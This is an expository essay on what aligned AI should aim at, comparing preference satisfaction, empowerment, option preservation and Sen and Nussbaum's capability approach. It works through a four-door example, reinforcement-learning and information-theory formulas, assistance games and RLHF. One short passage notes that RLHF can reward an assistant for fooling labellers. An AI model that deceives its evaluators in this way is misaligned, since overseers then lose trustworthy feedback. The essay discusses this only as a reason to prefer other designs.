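# Preference satisfaction, capabilities and open options as targets for aligned AI

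## The question and the tools for stating it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human purposes and values. It involves a technical question, how to build a given aim into a machine, and a normative one, which aim to build in. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) separates several candidate aims. A system could follow a person's instructions or the intentions behind them. It could satisfy the preferences that the person's behaviour reveals, or those the person would have if rational and informed. It could also promote the person's interests or act on moral values.

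One broad answer is preference satisfaction, which means bringing about whatever a person ranks higher. Another is to widen or protect what people are able to do, regardless of what they currently want, which is called an agency-centred target here. A "target" is what designers want a system to promote or protect, as distinct from the method they use to train it. "Assistant" means the system, whether a robot, a program or a language model.

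### Four doors

The following example slightly expands one that *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses to introduce its experiments on assistive agents. A person stands in a hall with four closed doors and must leave through one of them. Door A is too narrow for this person. Doors B and C lead to different rooms, and door D leads to the same room as C. An assistant can open doors, but it does not know where the person wants to go.

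If the target is preference satisfaction, the assistant should find out which room the person wants and open a door to it. It could ask, or it could use goal inference, which here means estimating the destination from the way the person turns. The estimate can be wrong. In the original example, the person wants C, but the robot infers B.

Under the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, the assistant should instead secure access to the rooms that the person has reason to value being able to enter. If the kitchen is behind C, that door matters even when the person is not hungry. Opening A achieves nothing, because the gap is too narrow for this person to pass through and so is not a real opportunity for them, though it might be one for somebody slimmer.

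Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect the future. An assistant that maximises it counts the distinct rooms the person can reach. It opens B and C, which gives two rooms, or log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely answers. Opening A or D as well leaves the count at two.

The last position is that an assistant should avoid closing off options. An assistant on its way to open door C, for example, must not jam door B. This principle alone gives the assistant no reason to open any door, and in practice designers combine it with some other task.

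The same ideas apply to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes an assistant that fills in the predictable stretches of text or code and leaves the design decisions to the user. It does not try to infer what the user is trying to write.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the formal work on these positions uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto (2018), *Reinforcement Learning*. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* reduces any problem of goal-directed learning to three signals: the agent's choices, the situation in which it makes them, and the reward that defines its goal.

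A **state**, *s*, describes the situation, including everything about the past that affects the future. In the hall example, a state records which doors are open and where the person is, but not the colour of the walls. Four doors, each open or shut, give 16 combinations, and the person can be in the hall or in either of two rooms, so there are 48 states.

An **action**, *a*, is a choice available in a state. The assistant can open one of the doors or wait; the person can try a door or wait. Since two parties act, the next state *s*′ depends on both, and Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write this dependence as

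P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ),

the probability of *s*′ given the current state, the human's action and the robot's. Both move at the same time, so the person cannot walk through a door on the very step at which it opens. The doors in this hall are reliable and every such probability is 0 or 1. If C is open and the person tries it, they end up in the room behind it with probability 1. If they try A, they stay where they are.

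A **policy**, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. The person's policy also depends on their goal *g*, so it becomes π(*a* | *s*, *g*). For example, when B and C are both open, someone who wants the room behind C goes through C. The assistant's policy cannot depend directly on *g* because the assistant does not observe *g*.

The **reward** is the number that tells an agent how it is doing. For a task with a goal, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, gives the simplest form:

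*R*(*s*, *a* | *g*) = 1 if the goal is reached, and 0 otherwise.

In the hall example, the assistant receives a reward of 1 when the person enters the room they want. Sutton and Barto warn that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game. The equivalent mistake in the hall would be to give a point for every open door. The assistant would then open all four, though opening two of them does nothing for the person.

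**Discounting** makes a later reward worth less than an earlier one. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total that counts, called the return, is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Murphy takes γ to mean that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. With γ = 0.9, the person has a one-in-ten chance of giving up at each step. If the assistant opens the right door at step 0 and the person walks through at step 1, the return is 0.9. If the assistant opens a wrong door first and the right one next, the person gets through at step 2 and the return is 0.81.

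The **value function** and the **Q-value** are expected returns. The value of a state is what an agent can expect from it while following a given policy; the Q-value also fixes the first action:

*V*(*s*) = E[*G* | start in *s*]

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*G* | start in *s*, take *a* first]

Suppose the assistant has learned that the person wants the room behind C, and that it acts as well as possible after its first move. With all doors shut, opening C or D has a Q-value of 0.9. Opening A, opening B and waiting each have a Q-value of 0.81, because they waste a step. The value of the state is the highest of these, 0.9. The choice of γ matters because every first move scores the same at either extreme. At γ = 1 they all score 1, because the right door opens sooner or later, so the assistant has no reason to hurry. At γ = 0 they all score 0, because the reward is always at least one step away.

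Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number over time. If they are right, much of the disagreement about targets is about which number to use. It could be 1 when the person gets the room they want, which only the person can confirm, or the logarithm of the number of rooms within reach, which the assistant can work out from the floor plan.

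### Uncertainty and influence in bits

An assistant that tries to infer the person's goal needs a **probability distribution over goals**, *p*(*g*), which gives each possible goal a probability and adds up to 1. With no evidence either way, the room behind B and the room behind C get ½ each. Now the person takes a step to the right, towards C. Say that people who want C step right 80% of the time and people who want B do so 20% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives

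*p*(C | right) = (0.8 × ½) / (0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × ½) = 0.8.

This changes what the assistant should do first. Opening C and then B has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882. The opposite order gives 0.828.

Some designs do not use *p*(*g*). In Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the robot has a list of goals that people might have and a model of how they would behave given each one, but it forms no belief about which goal anyone actually has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise hold that an observer needs probabilities over goals to infer a person's goal, but not to score how well placed that person is.

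**Entropy** measures how uncertain a distribution is:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Entropy is measured in bits, and *Coding Concepts and Reed-Solomon Codes* (2022) explains it as the smallest average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. Two equally likely rooms have an entropy of 1 bit, and *N* equally likely rooms have an entropy of log₂ *N* bits. After the step to the right, the 0.8 to 0.2 split has an entropy of about 0.72 bits. An assistant that is certain has an entropy of 0, even if it is wrong.

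**Mutual information** is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

The assistant's uncertainty about the goal is 1 bit before the step and 0.72 bits after it, whichever way the person steps. So the step provides about 0.28 bits of information about the goal.

The same formula can also measure influence, with *X* as the door the person chooses and *Y* as the room they end up in. If B and C are open and the person picks between them at random, an onlooker starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the room and has none left after learning the door, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If D is also open and the person picks each door a third of the time, they reach the room behind C and D twice as often as the other room, and the mutual information falls to 0.92 bits. The extra door seems to have reduced their influence, which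 is absurd. The drop comes from picking the three doors equally often, which makes one room more likely than the other. If they pick B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, the mutual information is 1 bit again.

For this reason the relevant quantity is usually the maximum over all ways of choosing, known as the **channel capacity**:

capacity = max over *p*(*x*) of *I*(*X*; *Y*).

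*A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes channel capacity as the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose input is a person's actions and whose output is future states. In the hall, empowerment is 1 bit when B and C are open, whether or not D is open too. It is 0 bits when only C is open, even if C is the door the person wants. It is also 0 bits when C and D are open but B is shut.

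These figures depend on which outcomes we count as different. The person must leave, so staying in the hall does not count as one. If it did, opening B and C would give three outcomes and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Door A would still add nothing, since trying it leaves the person in the hall, where they could have stayed anyway.

Information about the goal and influence over the outcome can each exist without the other. When only C is open, the person has no influence over where they end up, even if the assistant knows precisely what they want. Opening B as well gives the person 1 bit of influence, even if nobody has any idea which room they will choose.

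### Maximising and constraining

Designers can treat each of these aims as a quantity for the assistant to maximise or as a constraint it respects while pursuing something else. Gabriel links constraints to rights, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described as "side-constraints" on action.

Maximising the score and never removing access to a room can require different actions when opening some rooms means closing off others. Suppose the assistant could open a passage to two new rooms, but only by permanently sealing B. The person could then reach three rooms, the one behind C and the two new ones, and the score would rise from 1 bit to 1.58. An assistant that maximises the score would seal B, but one that follows a rule never to remove access to a room would not, even if the passage led to fifty new rooms.

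A penalty falls between these. The assistant maximises *G* − λ*d*, where *d* measures the damage to the person's options and λ sets how heavily it weighs. Sealing B then lowers the assistant's score, but a large enough gain in *G* can outweigh the loss. Several proposals for preserving options work this way, but Heitzig and Potham point out that the best-known of them measure what an action forecloses for the agent itself, not what the human can do.

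Preferences can serve as constraints too. An assistant might be free to do whatever it judges useful as long as it never forces anyone into an option they refuse.

Gabriel suspects that maximising is the easier of the two to build, because reinforcement learning already has that structure. The constrained learning methods Gabriel cites require designers to specify every constraint in advance, and the resulting systems tend to satisfy the constraints only approximately. Even in the hall, the constraints are hard to specify. A rule against sealing any door the person could use allows sealing A. Whether it should also allow sealing D, while C still leads to the same room, depends on whether the rule is meant to protect access to each door or to each room.

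### Options as means and options in themselves

People who agree that B should be open may disagree about why. One reason is that the person might turn out to want the room behind it. The open door is then a means, and its worth depends on how likely it is to be needed. Call the set of rooms a person can choose from their menu, *M*, and let *u*(*x*, *g*) be 1 if *x* is the room they want and 0 if not. As a means, the menu is worth

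Σ *p*(*g*) × max over *x* in *M* of *u*(*x*, *g*).

If the assistant assigns C a probability of 0.8, a menu with only that room is worth 0.8. Adding the other room raises the value to 1, so opening B is worth 0.2. If the assistant were certain about C, opening B would be worth nothing.

Another reason is that having the choice is itself good for the person, or is something the assistant owes them. On this view, having B available matters even when everyone knows the person will choose C. The formula then needs another term for the menu itself, and someone has to decide how large that term is and whether dull or useless options count towards it.

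Many writers hold both views. Du and colleagues argue mainly from means, since an assistant that removes obstacles helps people reach whatever goal they have, but they also speak of preserving the person's autonomy. Gabriel, summarising the economics of human development, writes that core capabilities "both constitute and support human flourishing", which would make them part of a good life as well as a means to it.

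Du and colleagues also describe a person whose way down a hallway is blocked by heavy objects. A robot could move the objects or carry the person. Similarly, in the hall with four doors, an assistant might be sure, correctly, that the person wants the room behind C. It could open B and C and let the person walk, or keep B shut and carry the person to C. The person reaches the same room either way. If options matter only as means, carrying the person takes away nothing of value, provided they do not mind being carried, but if options matter in themselves, it does take away something of value.

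How much this matters depends on how well assistants can predict people. If an assistant is 0.8 certain about C, opening B is worth 0.2 as a means. At 0.99 certainty, it is worth 0.01, and any other reason to open B has to come from the value of the choice itself.

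## Satisfying preferences

### Why defer to preferences

One possible standard for what counts as helping someone is that person's own ranking of the outcomes. The economist John Harsanyi called this principle "preference autonomy" and wrote that in deciding what is good for someone "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". De Vita quotes this passage in *Individual preferences and social justice* and then disputes it. Under Harsanyi's principle, if a user would rather spend a year learning the cello than earning money, an AI assistant should help with the cello, whatever its designers think of the choice.

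Happiness was an older standard. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, objects that people want more than pleasant states of mind. They want others to actually love and respect them, and would not settle for even a perfect illusion of this. Parents who make sacrifices for their children mainly want the children's happiness, not their own. A preference can be about anything in the world, so a target defined by preferences can include such aims.

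In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for a similar target on different grounds. He says machines should pursue our objectives because people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own. But we can seldom write our objectives down completely and correctly. A recommendation system designed to maximise clicks, for example, may manipulate users into clicking more predictably. Russell therefore proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what these are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them.

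Most of the proposal's appeal comes from the machine's uncertainty about people's preferences. A machine that can learn more about them has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, including, under some assumptions, being switched off, whereas one that can learn nothing further might as well average over the possible objectives and maximise the result. Russell adds that even a machine with no knowledge of a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which widen what the person can do. Preference satisfaction and the agency-centred targets therefore lead to much the same behaviour when the machine is ignorant of those preferences, but to different behaviour as it learns.

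### What a utility function represents

Suppose someone likes the kitchen better than the library and the library better than the hall. This ranking does not tell an assistant whether they would take a certain trip to the library over a gamble between the kitchen and the hall. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when a single set of numbers can settle all such questions. Their theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

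- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* prefers *A* to *C*.
- **Continuity:** if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
- **Independence:** a preference between *A* and *B* survives mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with any third lottery *C*.

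A person's preferences satisfy all four exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that

*A* is at least as good as *B* if and only if E[*u*(*A*)] ≥ E[*u*(*B*)].

To find the numbers, the assistant can set *u*(kitchen) = 1 and *u*(hall) = 0, then vary the odds of the gamble until the person is indifferent between it and the library. If that happens at a 70% chance of the kitchen, *u*(library) = 0.7. The assistant can then predict choices it has never seen. For example, an even chance of the kitchen or the library is worth 0.85, so this person should take it over an 80% chance of the kitchen and a 20% chance of the hall, which is worth 0.8.

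The library's 0.7 means only that it lies seven-tenths of the way from the hall to the kitchen, as measured by the gambles the person would accept. Multiplying all the numbers by 20 and adding 10 gives 30, 24 and 10, which represent the same preferences equally well. So 0.7 does not mean that the library gives 70% of the kitchen's pleasure, and nothing in the theorem allows a comparison with another person's 0.7. Harsanyi calls the utility function a convenient mathematical representation and notes that economists could do without it, at some inconvenience. The axioms also set no standard for what people should want, so someone with cruel preferences can satisfy all four.

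### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea of serving unknown preferences into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot share one reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*ₕ, *a*ᵣ; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a starting state and a value of θ from a distribution that both players know.
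2. The human sees θ. The robot does not.
3. Both see the current state, and each chooses an action.
4. The reward counts equally for both. Each sees what the other did, and the robot updates its probabilities for θ.
5. The environment moves to a new state, and the players return to step 3.

Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though no part of the reward mentions either.

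In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The reward for *p* paperclips and *q* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1. The human makes two items first. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected people to act this way would conclude that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

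So people who know that an assistant is learning from them have reason to behave differently, and an assistant that overlooks this can get stuck. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a case with toy blocks. A person wants one of two shapes. For the L-shape, the next block can go on top or at the side; for the other shape, it must go at the side. The person wants the other shape, to which the robot gives a probability of only 0.25, and puts the block at the side. If the robot assumes that people act as though alone, and that they choose at random between equally good moves, the probability rises to

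(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × ½) = 0.4.

The robot still favours the L and completes it. Assuming a more rational person does not help, since this figure already assumes perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead treats people's moves as partly chosen to signal which shape they want. Someone who wanted the L could have signalled that by building upwards, so a block at the side suggests the other shape. A later section takes up the harder question of whether behaviour can reveal preferences in general.

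For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to house-building in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Their assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the human's next actions, and plans with those predictions. With a simulated builder, it placed about a quarter of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert.

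These results show that the method can handle an enormous number of possible goals. But each participant saw the finished house on screen as a transparent blueprint, so they knew exactly what they were supposed to build. People who ask for help with a career or an essay often don't know exactly what they want.

### From choices to rewards

To learn from behaviour, an assistant needs a model of how preferences produce choices. The most common is the Boltzmann model:

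*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β E[*U*(*c*)]).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the options. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose what is best for them. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. In the hall with four doors, people who wanted room C stepped right 80% of the time. If stepping right is worth 1 to them and stepping left is worth 0, then β ≈ 1.39, because exp(1.39) ≈ 4, exp(0) = 1 and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

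The model allows only random mistakes, which become rarer as they become more serious. Real people also err systematically, for instance by misjudging small probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of Minecraft players, one of which approximates Boltzmann choice. After three minutes, that model had finished 79% of the house, while real players had finished 25%. It also predicted players' individual actions far worse than models that imitated recorded play. The best assistants were trained with a model that combined imitation and planning.

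Language models mostly learn from comparisons. A labeller sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Designers then fit a reward *r* to each reply with the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1:

*P*(*A* beats *B*) = exp(*r*(*A*)) / (exp(*r*(*A*)) + exp(*r*(*B*))).

Suppose labellers prefer reply *A* to reply *B* three times out of four, and *B* to *C* two times out of three. The odds are 3 to 1 and 2 to 1, and the reward gaps are the logarithms of these odds, ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If *r*(*C*) = 0, then *r*(*B*) ≈ 0.69 and *r*(*A*) ≈ 1.79. The formula predicts that *A* beats *C* six times out of seven, even though nobody has compared them. In practice, a neural network learns to assign rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible, so it can also score replies no labeller has seen. Reinforcement learning then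 adjusts the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

The gaps measure how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters to them. If 99 labellers in 100 prefer a reply without a spelling mistake, the gap is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. If only 75 in 100 prefer a reply with the right dose of a medicine, because the rest don't notice that the other reply's dose is wrong, the gap is ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

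This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues wrote that the dominant way to build general assistants was to train a model on large bodies of text and on example answers, then apply RLHF. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still treated RLHF as the conventional method in July 2026. Developers also use written principles. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to constitutions and to OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how the company's models should behave.

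RLHF trains an assistant to satisfy people's preferences, but without the uncertainty about those preferences that Russell wanted. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that it usually rewards one reply at a time, which gives the assistant little reason to ask what the user meant. Labellers can also mistake a bad answer for a good one, which rewards the assistant for fooling them. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them.

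### Which preferences, and why they count

Harsanyi describes a man named Ron with pneumonia. Medicine A would cure him, but he mistakenly believes B is the best treatment and asks for it. His **actual preference** is for B. His **informed preference**, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi thinks ethics should be based on informed preferences. He also excludes "spurious" ones, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands dozens of times a day or a taste someone pretends to have because it is fashionable.

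**Idealised preferences** correct the person's reasoning and values as well as their facts. They are what someone would want after thinking harder about what they care about. Each step away from actual preferences rules out more mistakes but leaves the assistant with less to observe. Harsanyi accepts that informed preferences are theoretical constructs. Edelman and colleagues object that someone must decide what counts as full information or a distorting condition, and cannot do so from preferences alone.

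An assistant can often avoid choosing between these standards. It can tell Ron that B does not work on his kind of pneumonia, and then his actual preference will probably change. The standards conflict when a person hears the facts and keeps the same preference. In his last illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he would rather "think in torment" than not think clearly. Harsanyi would accept that as an informed preference. An assistant working from idealised preferences would have to ask whether a wiser Freud would have taken the painkillers, and it is hard to see how anyone could check its answer.

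Philosophers disagree about why satisfying preferences is good for people. On one view, being well off consists in getting what you prefer, perhaps after your preferences are corrected for errors. Daniel Hausman holds instead that preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. They are good evidence when the person is trying to benefit themselves, knows the relevant facts and judges well, and weaker evidence when any of these conditions fails.

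Suppose a woman prefers to give a kidney to a stranger and be worse off herself. If satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, the donation makes her better off, unless the theory excludes preferences about other people. On Hausman's view, her preference is little evidence of what is good for her, because it is not about her own welfare. An assistant that aims at her welfare might then discourage the donation, while one that serves her preferences would help her arrange it. Russell's argument from entitlement supports helping whether or not the donation benefits her, so the case for respecting preferences does not depend on a theory of welfare.

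### Preferentism and incomparable values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the field relies too heavily on preferences. They identify four theses, which they call preferentism:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent these.
2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
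3. An AI system aligned with one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. An AI system aligned with many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

One can accept some of these and reject others. Russell, for example, wants machines to serve preferences, but also describes versions of the assistance game for people who are not fully rational or do not know their own preferences. Combining many people's preferences raises separate problems, which a later section covers.

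One of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objections is to the completeness axiom. They imagine someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. After long thought, this person cannot say that either is better. Philosophers test whether two such options are equal by slightly improving one of them, for example by adding $500 a year to the offer of moving. The improved offer is better than the original, so if staying and moving were equal, it would also be better than staying. But the person still cannot decide. Staying is therefore not better than moving, worse than it, or equal to it, although any utility function has to make it one of the three.

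A defender of utility can reply that the person has a ranking but has not yet worked it out. Choices alone may not show whether this is true. Suppose 99% of people in this position choose moving with the $500 over moving without it, 50% choose moving without it over staying, and 51% choose moving with it over staying. No set of Bradley–Terry rewards fits these figures, because the first two imply that the last should be 99%. But other models with a single utility function do fit. If a person's doubts about emigrating affect both moving options equally, the $500 will nearly always decide between those two options but will rarely change whether they prefer moving to staying.

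Another reply is that incomplete preferences are irrational because they expose people to losses. The person holding the improved offer might swap it for staying, and then swap staying for the original offer. They have no objection to either trade, but together the trades cost them $500 a year. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the person can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Their choice then depends on what they gave up earlier, which some decision theorists consider a fault. That seems a minor drawback compared with inventing a preference about whether to leave one's country.

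A third response accepts the gap and changes the mathematics. A **partial order** ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. One way to build it is with a set of utility functions, counting one option as better only if every function in the set agrees. The numbers here are illustrative:

| | Staying | Moving | Moving with $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom weighs more | 10 | 6 | 6.1 |
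| Security weighs more | 4 | 8 | 8.1 |

Both functions rank moving with the $500 above moving without it, but they rank staying differently. An assistant using the set would rule out moving without the $500 and let the person choose between the other two options. An assistant in a standard assistance game would treat the functions as two guesses about what the person wants. If it found them equally likely and could learn no more, it would average them, giving 7 for staying, 7 for moving without the $500 and 7.1 for moving with it. It would then recommend moving because of the $500, even though the person could not choose between moving and staying.

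Using a set of utility functions also has a drawback, because an assistant that must act when nobody is available to ask will need some further rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. For larger decisions, the objection succeeds against a single utility function. But a set of utility functions still represents preferences, so the objection's proponents need a further argument to show that preferences are the wrong target.

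### Norms and richer models of value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base that argument on where preferences come from. People prefer things for reasons, and their preferences shift with context, learning and circumstance, sometimes because hardship or manipulation has shaped them. An assistant that only matches preferences has no basis for deciding which of them to serve. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. A good assistant does not assume it knows what someone wants, respects the values behind their requests, and refuses to harm others on their behalf. In the emigration case, it would help the person understand both futures without steering them towards either.

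They add that RLHF already works somewhat like this. Labellers usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than reporting which reply they would like for themselves. Their choices are evidence about a norm, much as Hausman takes preferences to be evidence about welfare.

A defender of preferences can answer that agreement on a norm is itself a preference about how assistants should behave. An assistant also has to learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The two approaches will often lead to the same behavior in everyday tasks. They differ when a user in a rage asks for help hurting someone, or when a user's preferences conflict over time and the assistant must choose between them.

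Edelman and colleagues extend the criticism to written principles. If a user wants the answers to a take-home exam, a system told to "be helpful" might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts, and the instruction does not determine which. They call for "thick models of value", which record why a person holds a value and how it relates to others, and so separate lasting values from impulses and addictions. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice and what they would pay attention to in making it. Someone who might otherwise offer a political slogan may then talk about kindness or support.

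Edelman and colleagues concede that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The work also gives up some of the neutrality that made preferences attractive, because someone has to decide what counts as a value. One model they cite, by London and Heidari, measures the benefit of AI assistance by people's capabilities and functionings instead of their preferences.

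## Expanding capabilities

### What utility and resources leave out

The terms "capabilities" and "functionings" come from a debate about equality. In his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) compared several standards for dividing goods fairly and argued that all of them can fail the same person.

Suppose two people share an income of 100. One is disabled and gets half as much utility from any given income as the other. Say the disabled person's utility is ½√*x* and the other's is √*x*, where *x* is income. Utilitarians, who want the largest total utility, would give the disabled person 20 and the other person 80, because the other person gets more utility from the same income. People who want equal utilities would give the disabled person 80 and the other person 20. The philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods", such as income, rights and opportunities. His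 principle would give nobody extra for a disability, so each would get 50.

Even equal utility, which looks like the best of these, can fail to justify extra money for the disabled person. Sen imagines that this person has a jolly disposition, or aspirations so low that a rainbow delights them. If that adds 3.54 to their utility at every income, an even split already gives the two people equal utility, though the disabled person still cannot get about. Sen argued that if they still have a claim to help, it must rest on "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, feed and clothe oneself, and take part in the life of the community.

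Sen accused Rawls of a kind of fetishism for valuing goods instead of what goods do for people. Utility covers only what goods do to people's state of mind, which hardship can also shape, as a later section explains.

### Functionings, capability sets and freedom

Over the next twenty years, up to *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen turned this suggestion into a general framework. A **functioning** is something a person actually does or is, such as being well nourished. A **capability** is a functioning, or a combination of functionings, that the person has a real opportunity to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the formal right to vote but lacks the capability, because they live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and have no transport.

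Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, so their nutrition is the same, but the one who fasts could eat. For Sen, having that option makes their situations different, even if the person fasting never uses it.

People with the same goods can have different capabilities. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to someone who has learned to ride, but almost none to someone who never learned or is physically unable to. How much it helps also depends on the roads and on social rules, such as customs that forbid women to cycle. Sen calls these influences **conversion factors** because they determine how much functioning a person can get from a resource.

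Sen also separates two kinds of freedom. **Well-being freedom** is the freedom to achieve what makes one's own life go well. **Agency freedom** includes the freedom to pursue other things one values. Someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places may end up worse off and still value having had the chance. An assistant that aimed only to expand well-being freedom would have no reason to help this person, or the kidney donor in the previous section.

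London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt Sen's notation to write all this down:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

Here *x* lists the person's resources, *s* the conditions of their society and *c* their personal characteristics. The function *f* is a way of using the resources, and *b* lists the functionings that result. At the moment of choice, the person can pick *f* from the set of uses open to them, *F*, and *x* from the set of resources they can get, *X*, but must take *s* and *c* as given. The capability set contains every *b* within reach:

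*Q* = {*f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) : *x* in *X*, *f* in *F*}.

Suppose Paul and Ines each have $40 a week to spend. A bus pass costs $15, an online course $25 and a week of taxis $40. Ines uses a wheelchair and the buses have no ramps. The first number in each pair below is 1 if the person can get around town, and the second is 1 if they can study.

| Purchase | Paul | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
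| Bus pass | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Course | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Bus pass and course | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Taxis | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

They have the same money and face the same prices, but only Paul's *Q* contains (1, 1). Checking the two opportunities separately would miss this, because Ines can get around town or study, but she can't do both in the same week. Another $25 would let her do both by changing *X*, and ramps on the buses would let her do both by changing *s*. London and Heidari point out that choosing between such remedies is always partly an ethical question.

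### Which capabilities count

A capability set can grow in ways that don't matter, for example when a shop stocks a second brand of equally good washing liquid. Some additions are bad, such as the capability to become a hitman, which Ratti and Graves (2025) mention in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. An assistant meant to expand people's capabilities therefore needs to know which ones are worth expanding.

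Nussbaum answers with a list of ten "central human capabilities": staying alive; being healthy; being safe from assault; using one's senses, imagination and mind; having emotional attachments; planning one's own life; belonging with others as an equal ("affiliation"); living in relation to other species; playing; and having some control over one's surroundings. She argues that every government owes each citizen at least a threshold level of all ten, since a life lacking any one of them would fall short of human dignity, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. She keeps the wording abstract so that each country can fill in the details, and treats the list as open to revision.

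Sen agrees that some capabilities matter more than others but refuses to endorse "one pre-determined canonical list of capabilities, chosen by theorists". He thinks communities should decide which ones matter through public reasoning. Until they do, he holds that the capabilities that count are those people "have reason to value". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, scholars interpret this phrase in three ways: as what people have concluded is valuable, what they would conclude is valuable after proper reflection or debate, or what is valuable regardless of what they think. The second interpretation raises the same problem as idealised preferences, because somebody has to decide what counts as proper reflection.

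Critics of Nussbaum say that a philosopher's list leaves too little to democracy. One reply is that the list is a contribution to democratic debate, which citizens can accept or reject. Critics of Sen say he has never explained in detail how the public process should work. Nussbaum's list is the easier place for a designer to start, but Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear where the thresholds lie, and a designer who builds the list into an assistant has to set them. If that assistant serves people in many countries, its designer will also be making the local decisions that Nussbaum wanted to leave to each country.

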